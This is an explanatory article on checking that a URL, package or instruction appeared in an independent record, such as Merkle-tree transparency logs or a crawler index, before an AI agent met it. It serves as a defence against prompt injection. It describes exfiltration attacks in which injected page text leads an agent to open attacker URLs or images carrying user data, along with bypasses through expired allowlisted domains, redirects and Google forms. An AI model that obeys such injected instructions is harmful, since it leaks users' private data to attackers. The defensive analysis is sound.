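# Checking that a link, package or instruction existed before an AI agent met it: public append-only logs and private lookups

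## What it means to check that something existed before the conversation

A prior-existence check tests whether an item was on an independent record before a given interaction began. The item can be a web address, a software package or a written instruction. Forensic examiners use lists of known files to identify what is on a computer under investigation, and Windows has a rule that can block programs with no recorded history. A newer use is to safeguard AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by opening pages, installing software or sending messages. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, some of whom write with agents in mind.

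Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by passing the text to the database in a form that it can never run. Language models have no equivalent fix, because they predict the next token from all the text they are given and have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

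Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains an instruction to open a URL on another site with the user's email address added to the end. If the agent complies, the other site's server logs the URL, as servers ordinarily do, and the attacker reads the email address in the log. Moving private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) opens with a very similar example and adds that the request may happen in the background, while the software loads an image, so the user never notices. The programmer Simon Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, writes that an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

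Ordinary software can check whether an address was on a list on an earlier date, and persuasive wording on the page can't change the result. Looking for malicious text instead requires judgement. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares that task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, was written as a bland work email about a restructuring and succeeded in half of the test runs.

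### The three conditions

An item passes the check if it meets three overlapping conditions: it is on the record, it entered the record before the interaction started, and the record's keeper compiled the record without input from the interaction.

Without an outside record, the only evidence of an item's age is what comes with it, such as the date on a page, which the page's author can set to anything.

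If the check doesn't require an item to have existed before the conversation, an attacker can publish the item first and then point the agent to it. Putting up a web page takes minutes, as does uploading a package to a public software registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. An item's presence on a list when the agent checks therefore proves very little, and the record needs dates vouched for by someone other than the item's author. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) is an internet standard for this, in which an authority receives a hash of some data and returns a signed token with the time on it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. The standard calls for hash functions that nobody can reverse and for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. A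 digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a piece of data, and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

Such a token proves that the data existed by time t. The data may be much older. The token can also state a margin of accuracy, a, in which case the latest moment at which the authority can have issued it is t + a, and the cautious form of the time condition is t + a < s. All of this rests on the authority's clock, which is why the standard demands a trustworthy one. (A later section explains how an append-only log can prove age with less trust in its keeper.)

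The independence condition matters when a record shows that an entry exists but has no reliable date for it. If such a record also collects addresses from users' own traffic, an agent's first attempt to open an address containing a secret could add that address to the list, and the second attempt would pass. When t is known to be earlier than s, the condition is redundant, because nothing from the conversation can have reached the record by t.

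Secrets also often exist before the conversation. For example, an agent with access to a mailbox can read a password-reset link that arrived yesterday. *The Silent Spill* (2026) describes how web addresses have come to carry login tokens, document identifiers and recovery links, and how scanning services, code repositories and paste sites end up storing these addresses. PortSwigger's *Public listings have made sensitive data searchable due to misconfigured third-party services* covers a 2022 case in which the firm Positive Security searched the public records of urlscan.io, a service that scans submitted addresses. It found password-reset links, requests to sign documents, meeting invitations and PayPal invoices. Misconfigured security tools had apparently taken links from people's email and submitted them as public scans.

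A reset link that a mail scanner added to such a record yesterday, before the conversation started, technically meets all three conditions today. The independence condition therefore has to exclude private traffic in general, not only the present interaction. OpenAI states it in this wider form, saying that the crawler behind its link check has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data. A crawler that reads only public pages can still find a private link that someone else has leaked onto one, and OpenAI says only that a publicly known address is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data.

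### What a pass supports

What follows from a pass depends on the kind of item.

If a link's address was recorded before the conversation began, that is close to proof that nobody wrote the conversation's secrets into it. This applies only to the text of the address. An agent can still convey information through which old addresses it opens and in what order.

For a package version, the inference is weaker and more statistical. Researchers, automated scanners and early users have had time to notice something wrong with an old version, but its age doesn't show that any of them looked.

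If an instruction passes the check, nobody wrote it for this user in the middle of this task. It could still be a malicious instruction meant for any agent that reads it, and most of those that researchers have counted on the public web are of this general kind. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl, along with two services that scan internet-facing machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

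Many of the injections were also old. The team searched the Internet Archive for earlier copies of the affected pages from the crawl. Of the pages with a copy from three months before, 93.1% already carried an injection. At six months the share was 77.3%, and at twelve months it was 65.8%, or 5,672 of 8,620 pages. These figures do not give the typical lifetime of an attack, because a snapshot like this over-represents long-lasting injections and would probably miss one that was up for only a week. They do show that old text is not necessarily safe, since a rule that accepted any text with a year of history would have accepted thousands of these injections.

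It is less clear how much harm the old injections do. Many were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or notices meant to keep AI systems off a site. In the team's tests, small models complied at most 8% of the time, and other models complied less often. In a 2026 scan of the same public archive, Google found only a few injections aimed at stealing data, and those were crude. It also found 32% more injections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025.

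Whatever the item, passing the check doesn't show that it is safe, true or wanted. The time-stamp standard forbids the authority from examining the fingerprint it stamps, except to check its length, so a forged contract gets as good a time stamp as a real one. A link that cancels a newsletter subscription can be ten years old and legitimate, and the user may still not want an agent to open it.

### Names and content

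A web address or package name points to whatever its owner serves at the moment, and the owner can change that or lose the name to somebody else. In September 2025 Willison wrote about a flaw that the security firm Noma had found in Salesforce's agent product. Salesforce limited the sites from which its interface could load images, but one domain on the permitted list had expired. The researchers registered that domain, which was still on the list, and showed sales contacts' data arriving in their server logs. Salesforce corrected the list and added a mechanism to stop its agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

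The content at a fixed address routinely changes even when no one is attacking. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked the injections that sat in ordinary page elements and found that about 34% were gone, because advertisements had lapsed and site owners had edited their pages. An owner can also add an injection to a page that was clean when the crawler visited it.

A record of content stores hashes of that content. A large example is the National Software Reference Library, which the US standards agency NIST maintains. Its staff buy software or accept it as a donation, keep the originals under evidence-locker conditions and publish identifying data for the files. NIST's *NSRL Frequently Asked Questions* lists five measures for each file: two cryptographic hashes, a simpler checksum, the file name and the size. A file with a familiar name but altered content won't match the record,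 and a legitimate update won't match either until someone adds it.

The right kind of record depends on where the danger is. When an agent leaks data through a link, the address itself carries the data to the attacker's server, so a record of existing addresses is enough. That record gives almost no protection against what the page contains once the agent opens it. With a package, the danger is in the code, so the record has to identify the exact code, because a package name that has existed since 2015 can have a new version that appeared an hour ago.

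Digital signatures do not remove the difficulty, because they establish only who sent something and that nobody altered it on the way. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how a developer using the cloud provider's official command-line tool began to receive error responses that contained requests addressed to the developer's AI agent. The requests were for the computer's login name, its public IP address and the agent's instructions, among other things. The developer repeated the calls with a program that verified the server's certificate, a signed statement tying a key to a domain, and the certificate was valid. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data. Checking the domain's age or the signature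 would have found nothing wrong. Checking a record of content might have flagged the response as unfamiliar, but it would also have flagged legitimate responses, because live answers from a cloud service are new almost by definition.

### Known-bad and known-existing lists

Most people think of a security list as a list of bad things. The software blocks whatever is on the list and allows everything else, so an attacker can get past it by making something new. This is very easy with prompt injection, and David C warns against blocking known phrases because there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack. Phrase lists also flag harmless text. When Google ran a simple search for common injection phrases, most of the results were harmless, such as research papers, educational posts and articles about the problem. Khodayari and colleagues found 31,206 matches for 3,963 such phrases, and on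 inspection about half were real injections.

A known-existing list, by contrast, blocks items that are new, so an attacker has to reuse something old or plan ahead and wait. Being on the list doesn't show whether an item is safe or harmful. The law-enforcement officials who steer NIST's library regard its files as "known", and as neither known good nor known bad. NIST deliberately includes hacking tools in the library. Several investigators had reported alerts for hacker files, typically ten or twelve, on the machines they were examining. NIST's explanation is that someone had marked every file belonging to the library's hacking programs as malicious, although a few of those files are common components of harmless software.

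Working systems often combine the two ideas with others. The Windows rule in Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* blocks a program from launching unless it meets "a prevalence, age, or trusted list criterion", so a brand-new program can run if it is on the trusted list.

### How a check can fail

A harmful item can pass, for the reasons above: it was harmful all along, or its name outlived its content.

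Harmless items can also fail the check. This morning's news article is not yet on the record, and a private document that a colleague has just shared should never be on it. The usual remedy is to ask the user, but users are poor judges. Willison reports a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent and were asked partway through to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic was arguing for an automated reviewer, which is a reason to treat the result with some caution, but the refusal rate is so low that users would still look like poor judges if it were somewhat off. Frequent false alarms probably make users less careful, and OpenAI gives the risk of training people to click through warnings as one reason to avoid overly strict rules.

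Finally, the lookup itself can leak private information. The simplest way to check whether a URL is on a record that someone else keeps is to send them the URL. If it contains a user's email address, the record's keeper receives that too, even if the URL isn't on the record and the agent never opens it.

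## How an append-only log proves that an entry is present and how old it is

A time-stamping authority can backdate a document undetected, because its signature is just as valid with a false date. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for a scheme in which the service could not issue a false date.

Their main idea was to link the stamps in a chain. The service numbers its requests, and each certificate it signs contains the time, the hash of the client's document, and data from the previous certificate. To backdate a document to last March, the service would need the document's hash to appear in the certificates it issued just after that date, which other clients already hold. It can't post-date a document either, because a certificate must contain data from the requests just before it, and for a future date those haven't arrived. Anyone who doubts a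 certificate can ask the next client in the chain for theirs, and continue down the chain until satisfied. The only remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a whole chain that is longer than the doubter is willing to check.

Following a chain can take N steps if the doubter trusts only one certificate in every N. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, cut this to about log2(N) steps by arranging the hashes in a tree, a structure Ralph Merkle had earlier used for a directory of public keys. They suggested printing the hash at the top of each day's tree in a newspaper. Libraries in many places would keep copies on microfilm, and nobody could alter them all. Today's transparency logs are public append-only lists whose operators can be caught cheating. They keep the Merkle tree but use signatures instead of the newspaper.

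### A proof over eight entries

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the tree exactly. Suppose a log has eight entries, d0 to d7, and uses a hash function H with 32-byte outputs. The hash of entry d0 is h0 = H(0 ‖ d0), where ‖ joins data end to end. Each hash higher in the tree covers the two directly below it, so h01 = H(1 ‖ h0 ‖ h1). The 0 and 1 at the front distinguish the two kinds of hash. Without them, someone could pass off a pair of joined hashes as an entry.

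```
                     root
                /            \
          h0123                h4567
         /     \              /     \
      h01       h23        h45       h67
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
```

An inclusion proof is the short list of hashes that someone needs in order to get from one entry to the root. For d5 the list is h4, h67, h0123. A client who has d5, its position and a root that it trusts does the following:

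1. Hash d5 to get h5.
2. Join h4 and h5, and hash them to get h45.
3. Join h45 and h67, and hash them to get h4567.
4. Join h0123 and h4567, hash them, and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, d5 is in the tree. The position shows which side each supplied hash goes on. In binary, 5 is 101, and reading from the right, a 1 puts the hash on the left and a 0 puts it on the right. The client never sees the other seven entries. To prove a false entry, a cheat would have to find different data with the same hash somewhere along the path, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

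Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 960 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) applied the same tree to a log of AI agents' actions and measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries.

The number of entries doesn't have to be a power of two. The left branch holds the largest power-of-two number of entries that is smaller than the total, and the right branch holds the rest. Each branch is then split by the same rule, so the tree's shape depends only on the number of entries.

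### Checkpoints and consistency proofs

The client gets the root hash it needs for comparison from a checkpoint, which is the operator's signed statement of the log's size and root hash. In Certificate Transparency, a checkpoint is called a signed tree head. It commits the operator to every entry up to that size, because changing any of them would change the root hash.

When the log grows, the operator publishes a new checkpoint, and a consistency proof shows that the new state only adds to the old one. Suppose a client saved the checkpoint when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The proof is h45, h67, h0123. The client first hashes h0123 with h45, which must give the old root. It then hashes h45 with h67 to get h4567, and h0123 with h4567, which must give the new root. Both calculations use the same h0123 and h45, so the first six entries have not changed. If the operator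 had altered d2 in the meantime, h0123 would be different in the new tree, and no single value would produce both roots.

Some of these proofs are shorter. When the log grows from four entries to eight, the proof needs only h4567, because the client already has h0123, the old root. For a log of n entries, the longest proof has ⌈log2(n)⌉ + 1 hashes, or 31 for a billion entries.

Honest operators can't quietly correct a mistake in a log either. IPng Networks, an independent operator of certificate logs, started a production log in August 2025. A software bug then put incorrect data into two entries in one part of the log, so IPng retired that part on 8 September and opened a replacement under another name.

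### Split views, witnesses and monitors

A consistency proof compares two states that the same person has seen, so an operator can defeat it by keeping two logs. *Gyokuro* (2026) describes a dishonest operator who puts a malicious certificate in log A and leaves it out of log B. The operator shows log A to browsers, so that the certificate appears to be open to public scrutiny, and shows log B to the people who scrutinise certificates. Each log only adds entries, so both pass every consistency check. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) formally defines this split-view attack as one in which a client has verified an entry against a checkpoint that it accepts, while another client accepts a checkpoint for a log without that entry. Laurie and colleagues concede that their auditing can't stop this, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

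The two sides can detect the cheat by comparing checkpoints. Researchers call it gossip when they do this directly, but browsers have no standard way to communicate with each other. Alternatively, independent parties called witnesses can countersign checkpoints. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed this for time, naming, certificate and software-update services. A witness stores the latest checkpoint it has received from each log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness checks a consistency proof between the two and signs only if the proof holds.

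Clients then refuse checkpoints with too few witness signatures. Suppose everyone uses the same ten witnesses and requires seven signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints need fourteen signatures between them, so at least four witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. In general, with M witnesses and a quorum of N, a split view requires at least 2N − M dishonest witnesses. If the quorum is half the witnesses or fewer, a split view is possible even when every witness is honest.

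Witnesses don't read the entries. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* points out that a witness to a log of device firmware couldn't tell whether the firmware was legitimate. Monitors check the entries for any that should not be there. To do this, a monitor has to know what belongs in the log, and for certificates that information usually comes from the domain's owner.

Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes a subtler attack that works even when all the witnesses are honest. The operator keeps giving one monitor the same old checkpoint, or sends it newer ones very slowly. Meanwhile, the operator adds a malicious entry, and the victim's software accepts it because it has an inclusion proof in a properly witnessed checkpoint. Every signature is genuine, and nobody can prove misconduct afterwards. The remedy is for each witness to sign the time along with the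 checkpoint, so the monitor can see that its copy is out of date.

| Cheat | How it comes to light |
|---|---|
| Altering or removing an old entry | Anyone with an earlier checkpoint asks for a consistency proof |
| Showing different logs to different people | Witnesses refuse to sign the second version, or users compare checkpoints |
| Keeping a monitor on an old checkpoint | The monitor reads the time in the witness signatures |
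| Promising to add an entry and never doing it | Someone who holds the promise asks for an inclusion proof |
| Adding a harmful entry openly | A monitor recognises it |

### Whose clock dates an entry

The operator of a certificate log writes the dates in both its entries and its checkpoints. Laurie and colleagues do not require entries to be in strict chronological order, so an entry with an old date can appear at the end of the log without breaking any rule. Relying on these dates alone means trusting the operator, just as one would have to trust the time-stamping authority that Haber and Stornetta were trying to do without.

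Witness signatures are better evidence. Under *tlog cosignature*, a specification for them, each signature includes the witness's own time. By signing, the witness states that, as of that time, the largest consistent version of the log it has seen has this root. Suppose that in March witnesses signed the specification's example checkpoint, for a log of 20,852,163 entries, and that in June the operator and an attacker agree to add an entry dated January. The new entry has to go after the existing ones, so no inclusion proof can connect it to the March checkpoint. A careful client therefore ignores the date inside an entry and uses the time of the earliest witnessed checkpoint that contains the entry. To back-date the entry, the attacker would need enough witnesses to sign a false time. A client that allows for up to f dishonest witnesses can discard the f earliest signature times and use the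 next one.

Software that saves its own checkpoints doesn't have to trust anyone else's clock. Suppose an agent's software downloads a checkpoint at six every morning, and at ten a web page links the agent to an item. If the item has an inclusion proof in the six o'clock checkpoint, it existed before ten, even if the operator and all the witnesses work for the attacker, because nobody can compute a root over data that doesn't exist yet. In the previous section's terms, t is earlier than s, whatever the operator's clock showed. The drawback is that any item added to the log after the six o'clock checkpoint fails the check.

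Like the authority's token in the previous section, a log shows only that the data existed by a certain time. Haber and Stornetta treat a time stamp as evidence only that a document "has not been back-dated". To show that a document is recent, its author has to include something that nobody could have predicted earlier. A prior-existence check doesn't need evidence that the document is recent.

Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme without a central service, which uses the document's hash to select k people at random to sign and date it. If a fraction ε of the population is corrupt, a forger has to try about (1/ε)^k documents to find one whose signers are all corrupt. With one person in ten corrupt and twenty signers, that is 10^20 attempts. Current clients instead use a fixed list of witnesses, so whoever configures a client has to judge whether those particular organisations are trustworthy.

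A time stamp can also stay trustworthy after its hash function is broken, if it is renewed in time. Once someone can find collisions, meaning two different inputs with the same hash, certificates that rely on that function become doubtful. Bayer and colleagues propose stamping the document and its old certificate together, using a newer method, before that happens. They correct the 1991 paper, which proposed renewing the certificate alone, because a forger who can find collisions could attach the renewed certificate to a different document.

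### Proving that an item is absent

A plain log keeps its entries in order of arrival, so an item could be anywhere in it. Confirming that an item is absent requires reading the whole log.

Proofs of absence need a tree in which the item itself determines its place. If the hash of a name fixes the one position where its entry can be, a short proof that the position is empty shows that the name has no entry. In a sorted tree, it is enough to prove that the entries on either side of the gap are next to each other. *TAP* (2022) describes CONIKS, a system for publishing which encryption key belongs to which user, as extending the certificate-log design with efficient proofs of absence. Its users can check that nobody has registered an unauthorised key under their name. However, new entries can now fall anywhere in the tree, not just at the end, so a simple consistency proof no longer shows that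 the operator has only added entries. Designers can make this provable again by keeping a chronological log of the tree's successive roots.

An agent checking for prior existence seldom needs a proof of absence, because it can treat a missing inclusion proof as a failed check. If an operator wrongly denies having an item, the result is a false alarm, but the agent doesn't open anything it shouldn't. Such a proof matters more when the agent needs to know whether anyone has since withdrawn an item, as with revoked certificates.

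### Certificate Transparency

The web certificate system is the largest test of these ideas. Browsers trust hundreds of certificate authorities, the organisations that sign certificates, and a failure at any of them can endanger sites that never dealt with it. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) calls this the wake-up call that led to Certificate Transparency, in which authorities put the certificates they issue on public logs.

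The authority first signs a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate, and sends it to several logs. Each log's operator replies with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the entry within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, conventionally 24 hours. The authority puts the SCTs into the final certificate, and the website presents them to every browser that connects. The delay lets authorities issue certificates without waiting for the logs to add the entries to their trees.

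Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from two different logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. At least two of the SCTs must come from logs run by different operators. Chrome stops enforcing the rule if its list of approved logs is more than 70 days old, because an outdated list might make it reject good certificates with SCTs from new logs.

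No major browser asks for an inclusion proof. Asking the log about a site's certificate would take time and tell the operator which site the user was visiting. Browsers therefore accept the operator's promise to add the certificate to the log, and leave others to check whether the operator kept it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) counts seven or eight trusted log operators, depending on the browser. An attacker who controls a certificate authority needs the help of only two of them to get a browser to accept a certificate that was never logged.

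Treitz modelled the arrangement in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove there are none, to test whether a false certificate always leaves enough evidence to identify the people responsible. It does when the logs and the monitor are honest, but not when the logs may be dishonest, because an operator can issue the promise and then hide the entry from the monitor.

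Chrome partly addresses this with SCT auditing. Users who opt in send Google a random sample of the certificates and SCTs they have received, and Google checks that the entries are in the logs. Treitz proved that for an audited certificate this removes the need for honest logs, provided that Google's monitor is honest and knows which certificates the domain owner authorised. If Chrome audits each certificate with probability p and an attacker uses false certificates n times, the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For illustration, if p were one in a thousand, a thousand uses would give a 63% chance of exposure.

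Gossip about checkpoints is less effective in the same model. It exposes an operator who shows different logs to different people, but the monitor never receives the certificate, so it can't determine whether the authority cheated too. A monitor can also receive a false certificate and do nothing, and no current mechanism would reveal that failure. Treitz sketches a fix in which the monitor gives signed receipts.

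### The newer logs

Operating a log of the original design is expensive. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt was paying almost a million dollars a year to run its own. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Each six-month section of its log took up 7 to 10 terabytes in a database, and people trying to read the whole log regularly overloaded the servers. Important logs had also missed the merge deadline several times, which can lead browsers to stop trusting a log.

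The newer design, which Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023, stores the tree as ordinary files called tiles, each with 256 elements. A tile of hashes covers eight levels of the tree, so a client can build an inclusion proof for a billion-entry log from about four tiles. The server calculates nothing and sends every reader the same files, which are easy to cache. Feisty Duck's *waiting for static ct logs* reports that Valsorda puts the cost of Tuscolo, the first such log, at about $10,000 a year.

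Let's Encrypt's version also has no merge delay. It holds each submission briefly, adds a batch to the tree and only then returns the SCTs, which include each entry's position. The design would also let an operator fix an entry's position, return the SCT and publish the tiles later, as Matthew McPherrin notes in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (2025), a discussion on the log policy mailing list.

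Chrome began accepting tile-based logs in early 2025, on condition that each certificate also had an SCT from a log of the older design. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed on behalf of the Chrome team to drop that condition, and said certificate authorities could rely on the change from mid-March 2026 at the earliest. Chrome's policy no longer includes the condition. Let's Encrypt scheduled the shutdown of its own older logs for 28 February 2026, but both designs were still in use that spring. In *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026), a contributor reports trouble reading several older logs from DigiCert, Google and TrustAsia. Certificates with SCTs only from those logs were reaching CRLite, a compressed list of revoked certificates, slowly if at all, because the logs took too long to read even though their entries were public.

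Chrome's policy doesn't require witness signatures, and the general-purpose witness networks are young. In 2026 the Google team behind transparency.dev was running staging witnesses and still preparing a production one. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports the same for IPng's own witnesses. Browser users therefore don't yet get the strong protection against back-dating, although it is well specified.

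### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into network addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025 the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests.

Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within 33 minutes of issue. The other seven stayed valid for between about nine days and more than three months. Three were still valid when somebody posted about the problem on Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first certificate was issued. Two people reported it through Cloudflare's bug-reporting programme on 2 and 3 September, but staff misjudged both reports. A message to a public mailing list on 3 September reached the right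 team, and Fina had revoked the rest by the next morning.

Cloudflare is unusually well placed to notice unexpected certificates, because it operates certificate logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about such certificates. Yet it lists three failures of its own. Its monitor didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The company hadn't built enough filtering for the number of certificates issued for its many names. It also hadn't turned on alerts for all of its domains, because they were so noisy.

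Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, though it can't see most kinds of interception between a user and its service. Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did. The discovery was partly luck, because most software that looks up domain names doesn't require certificates to be logged. Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs, and they would still have worked with any such software that trusted Fina.

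### What gets into a log

Certificate logs are nearly complete because browsers refuse certificates without SCTs, which gives authorities a strong reason to log their certificates. Some customers still asked for exceptions, often to keep internal names private. DigiCert, a large authority, used to grant such requests but announced that it would log all newly issued public certificates from 1 June 2026.

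Some package registries use logs of this kind, but no comparable rule requires ordinary web pages or written instructions to be logged. An agent that did not find an instruction in such a log would learn only that nobody had submitted it. Certificate logs accept only certificates that lead back to a recognised authority, partly to keep out floods of junk. A log that accepted anything from anyone would also accept an attacker's text, and the attacker could submit it well in advance.

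Inclusion does not mean that anyone has approved an entry. Fina issued one of the certificates for 1.1.1.1 on 24 May 2025. If it logged the certificate at about that time, as authorities normally do, the entry was around a hundred days old when the first public report appeared. The entry would have had a valid inclusion proof throughout that time, and even a rule requiring three months of public history would have accepted it before then.

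## Checking a link against a record of the public web

No transparency log covers the addresses of ordinary web pages. The nearest equivalent is a web index, the record of addresses that a search engine's crawler builds by following links from page to page. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT checks links against such an index, and gave the details in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had reported the underlying flaw almost three years earlier, discusses the paper in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

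### How the check works

OpenAI describes a process with these steps:

1. A crawler scans public pages and records the addresses it finds, without access to anyone's conversations.
2. During a conversation, an agent is about to retrieve an address on its own, perhaps to open an article or display an image.
3. Before the request goes out, OpenAI's software looks for that exact address in the index.
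4. If the address is there, the agent loads it and the user sees no warning.
5. If it isn't, the software treats the address as unverified. It either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

The software has to compare the whole address because any part of it can contain private information. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a link to a car-search site that ends in "London" because ChatGPT knows that the user lives there. Opening the link would reveal to the site where the user lives, even if the site is old and reputable.

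A URL that matches the index can still reveal something about the user. If the crawler has already recorded the London page, the agent can open it without asking, and the site learns that this visitor is interested in London. But a page for a large city is likely to be in the index because other pages link to it, while a page for the user's own street and house number probably isn't. In practice, the check partly tests how unusual a URL is, and unusual URLs tend to reveal the most.

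The published steps set no minimum age, so an address that the crawler recorded an hour ago would pass. The protection comes from the crawler's independence. An attacker can put up a page and wait for the crawler to find it, but can't write a user's secret into the address without knowing the secret. The attacker can still learn something from which recorded addresses the agent opens. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in the paper.

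Rehberger also understands that ChatGPT treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat once the user has typed it into a message. This exception is reasonable because the user already has the address and chose to mention it. It also lets people ask about private or very new pages that no crawler has seen.

OpenAI claims only that the check keeps the agent from quietly leaking the user's data through the address itself. The page at that address can still contain lies or malicious instructions. The check is a second line of defence. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier, because its safety training leads the agent to refuse.

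### Redirects and lists of trusted sites

Letting the agent open links only to well-known websites would be simpler, but OpenAI rejected this as a complete solution, partly because many legitimate sites use redirects, which send the visitor on to another address. If the software checks only the first domain, an attacker can sometimes route a request through a trusted site to their own server. The security company Tenable (2025) got past an earlier version of OpenAI's check with links that began at bing.com.

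Exact matching handles redirects better. Many redirect links contain their destination, so changing the destination creates a new address, which fails the check. If the redirect link is old, the forwarding server has received nothing from the conversation that it could pass on. But if the user is signed in to the forwarding site, its server can identify the user and could put account details into the next address. Software therefore has good reason to check every address in a chain of redirects.

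A trusted domain is also a risk if strangers can use it to collect data. Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, describes an email assistant that could load images from Google's document site, where an attacker had set up a form that stored any data sent in the address. An exact-match rule would probably have stopped those requests, because each address would have been new. It would not have stopped another leak in the same collection, in which an agent uploaded files to an approved address. The data was in the request body, so the address never changed.

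OpenAI also objects that trusted lists would cause the warning fatigue mentioned earlier, because people visit far more sites than any list holds and the software would keep interrupting them.

### From url_safe to Safe Url

In April 2023, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT would display an image from any address, so a malicious instruction could make it request an "image" whose address contained part of the conversation. OpenAI had no programme for rewarding such reports at the time, and Rehberger found little interest in fixing the problem. Microsoft received the same report about Bing Chat and responded in May 2023 with a Content-Security-Policy header, a setting that tells the browser which sites a page may load content from.

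Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes OpenAI's first fix, made in December 2023. The ChatGPT web page began sending each image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe, and didn't load the image if the service classified the address as unsafe. This lookup disclosed nothing new, because OpenAI already had the conversation.

Anyone can read the Content-Security-Policy header that a browser enforces, but OpenAI didn't publish the criteria behind url_safe, so Rehberger had to work them out by testing. Puzzlingly, the service approved one image on Rehberger's own site and refused another with an almost identical address. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI might be checking Bing's index to see whether an address already existed. The guess was wrong about Bing, since OpenAI now uses its own index, but it was close to the principle that OpenAI described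 two years later.

The fix also worked only in versions of the app that requested the check, which the web version did but the iPhone app at the time did not. Rehberger suggested moving the check to OpenAI's servers, where it would cover every version, and thought OpenAI might have avoided this so it could display answers as the model produced them.

Researchers kept finding ways past url_safe. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* dates several of these to an October 2024 report. OpenAI strengthened url_safe around August 2025, which stopped the attacks Rehberger had demonstrated publicly.

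By March 2026 OpenAI was calling the mechanism Safe Url. It covered pages and bookmarks that the agent opened in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. It also covered searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that writes long reports from many sources. Rehberger considers the new design a significant improvement, but warns that developers at a large company may not know the check exists and may ship a feature without it.

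Google has a similar rule. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that addresses written by the model could leak private information, so Chrome restricts them to "known, public URLs". A fixed check enforces this, without relying on a model's judgement. A separate model, which doesn't see the untrusted page content, considers whether a site new to the task is relevant to the user's request.

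### What the crawler doesn't record

A site can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file that names individual crawlers and the parts of the site each may visit. According to OpenAI's crawler documentation, GPTBot collects pages for training models, OAI-SearchBot collects them for search results, and ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question requires it. The help page on links says that OpenAI scans websites for search and uses what it learns in deciding when to ask for approval, so OAI-SearchBot is probably the crawler that matters most here.

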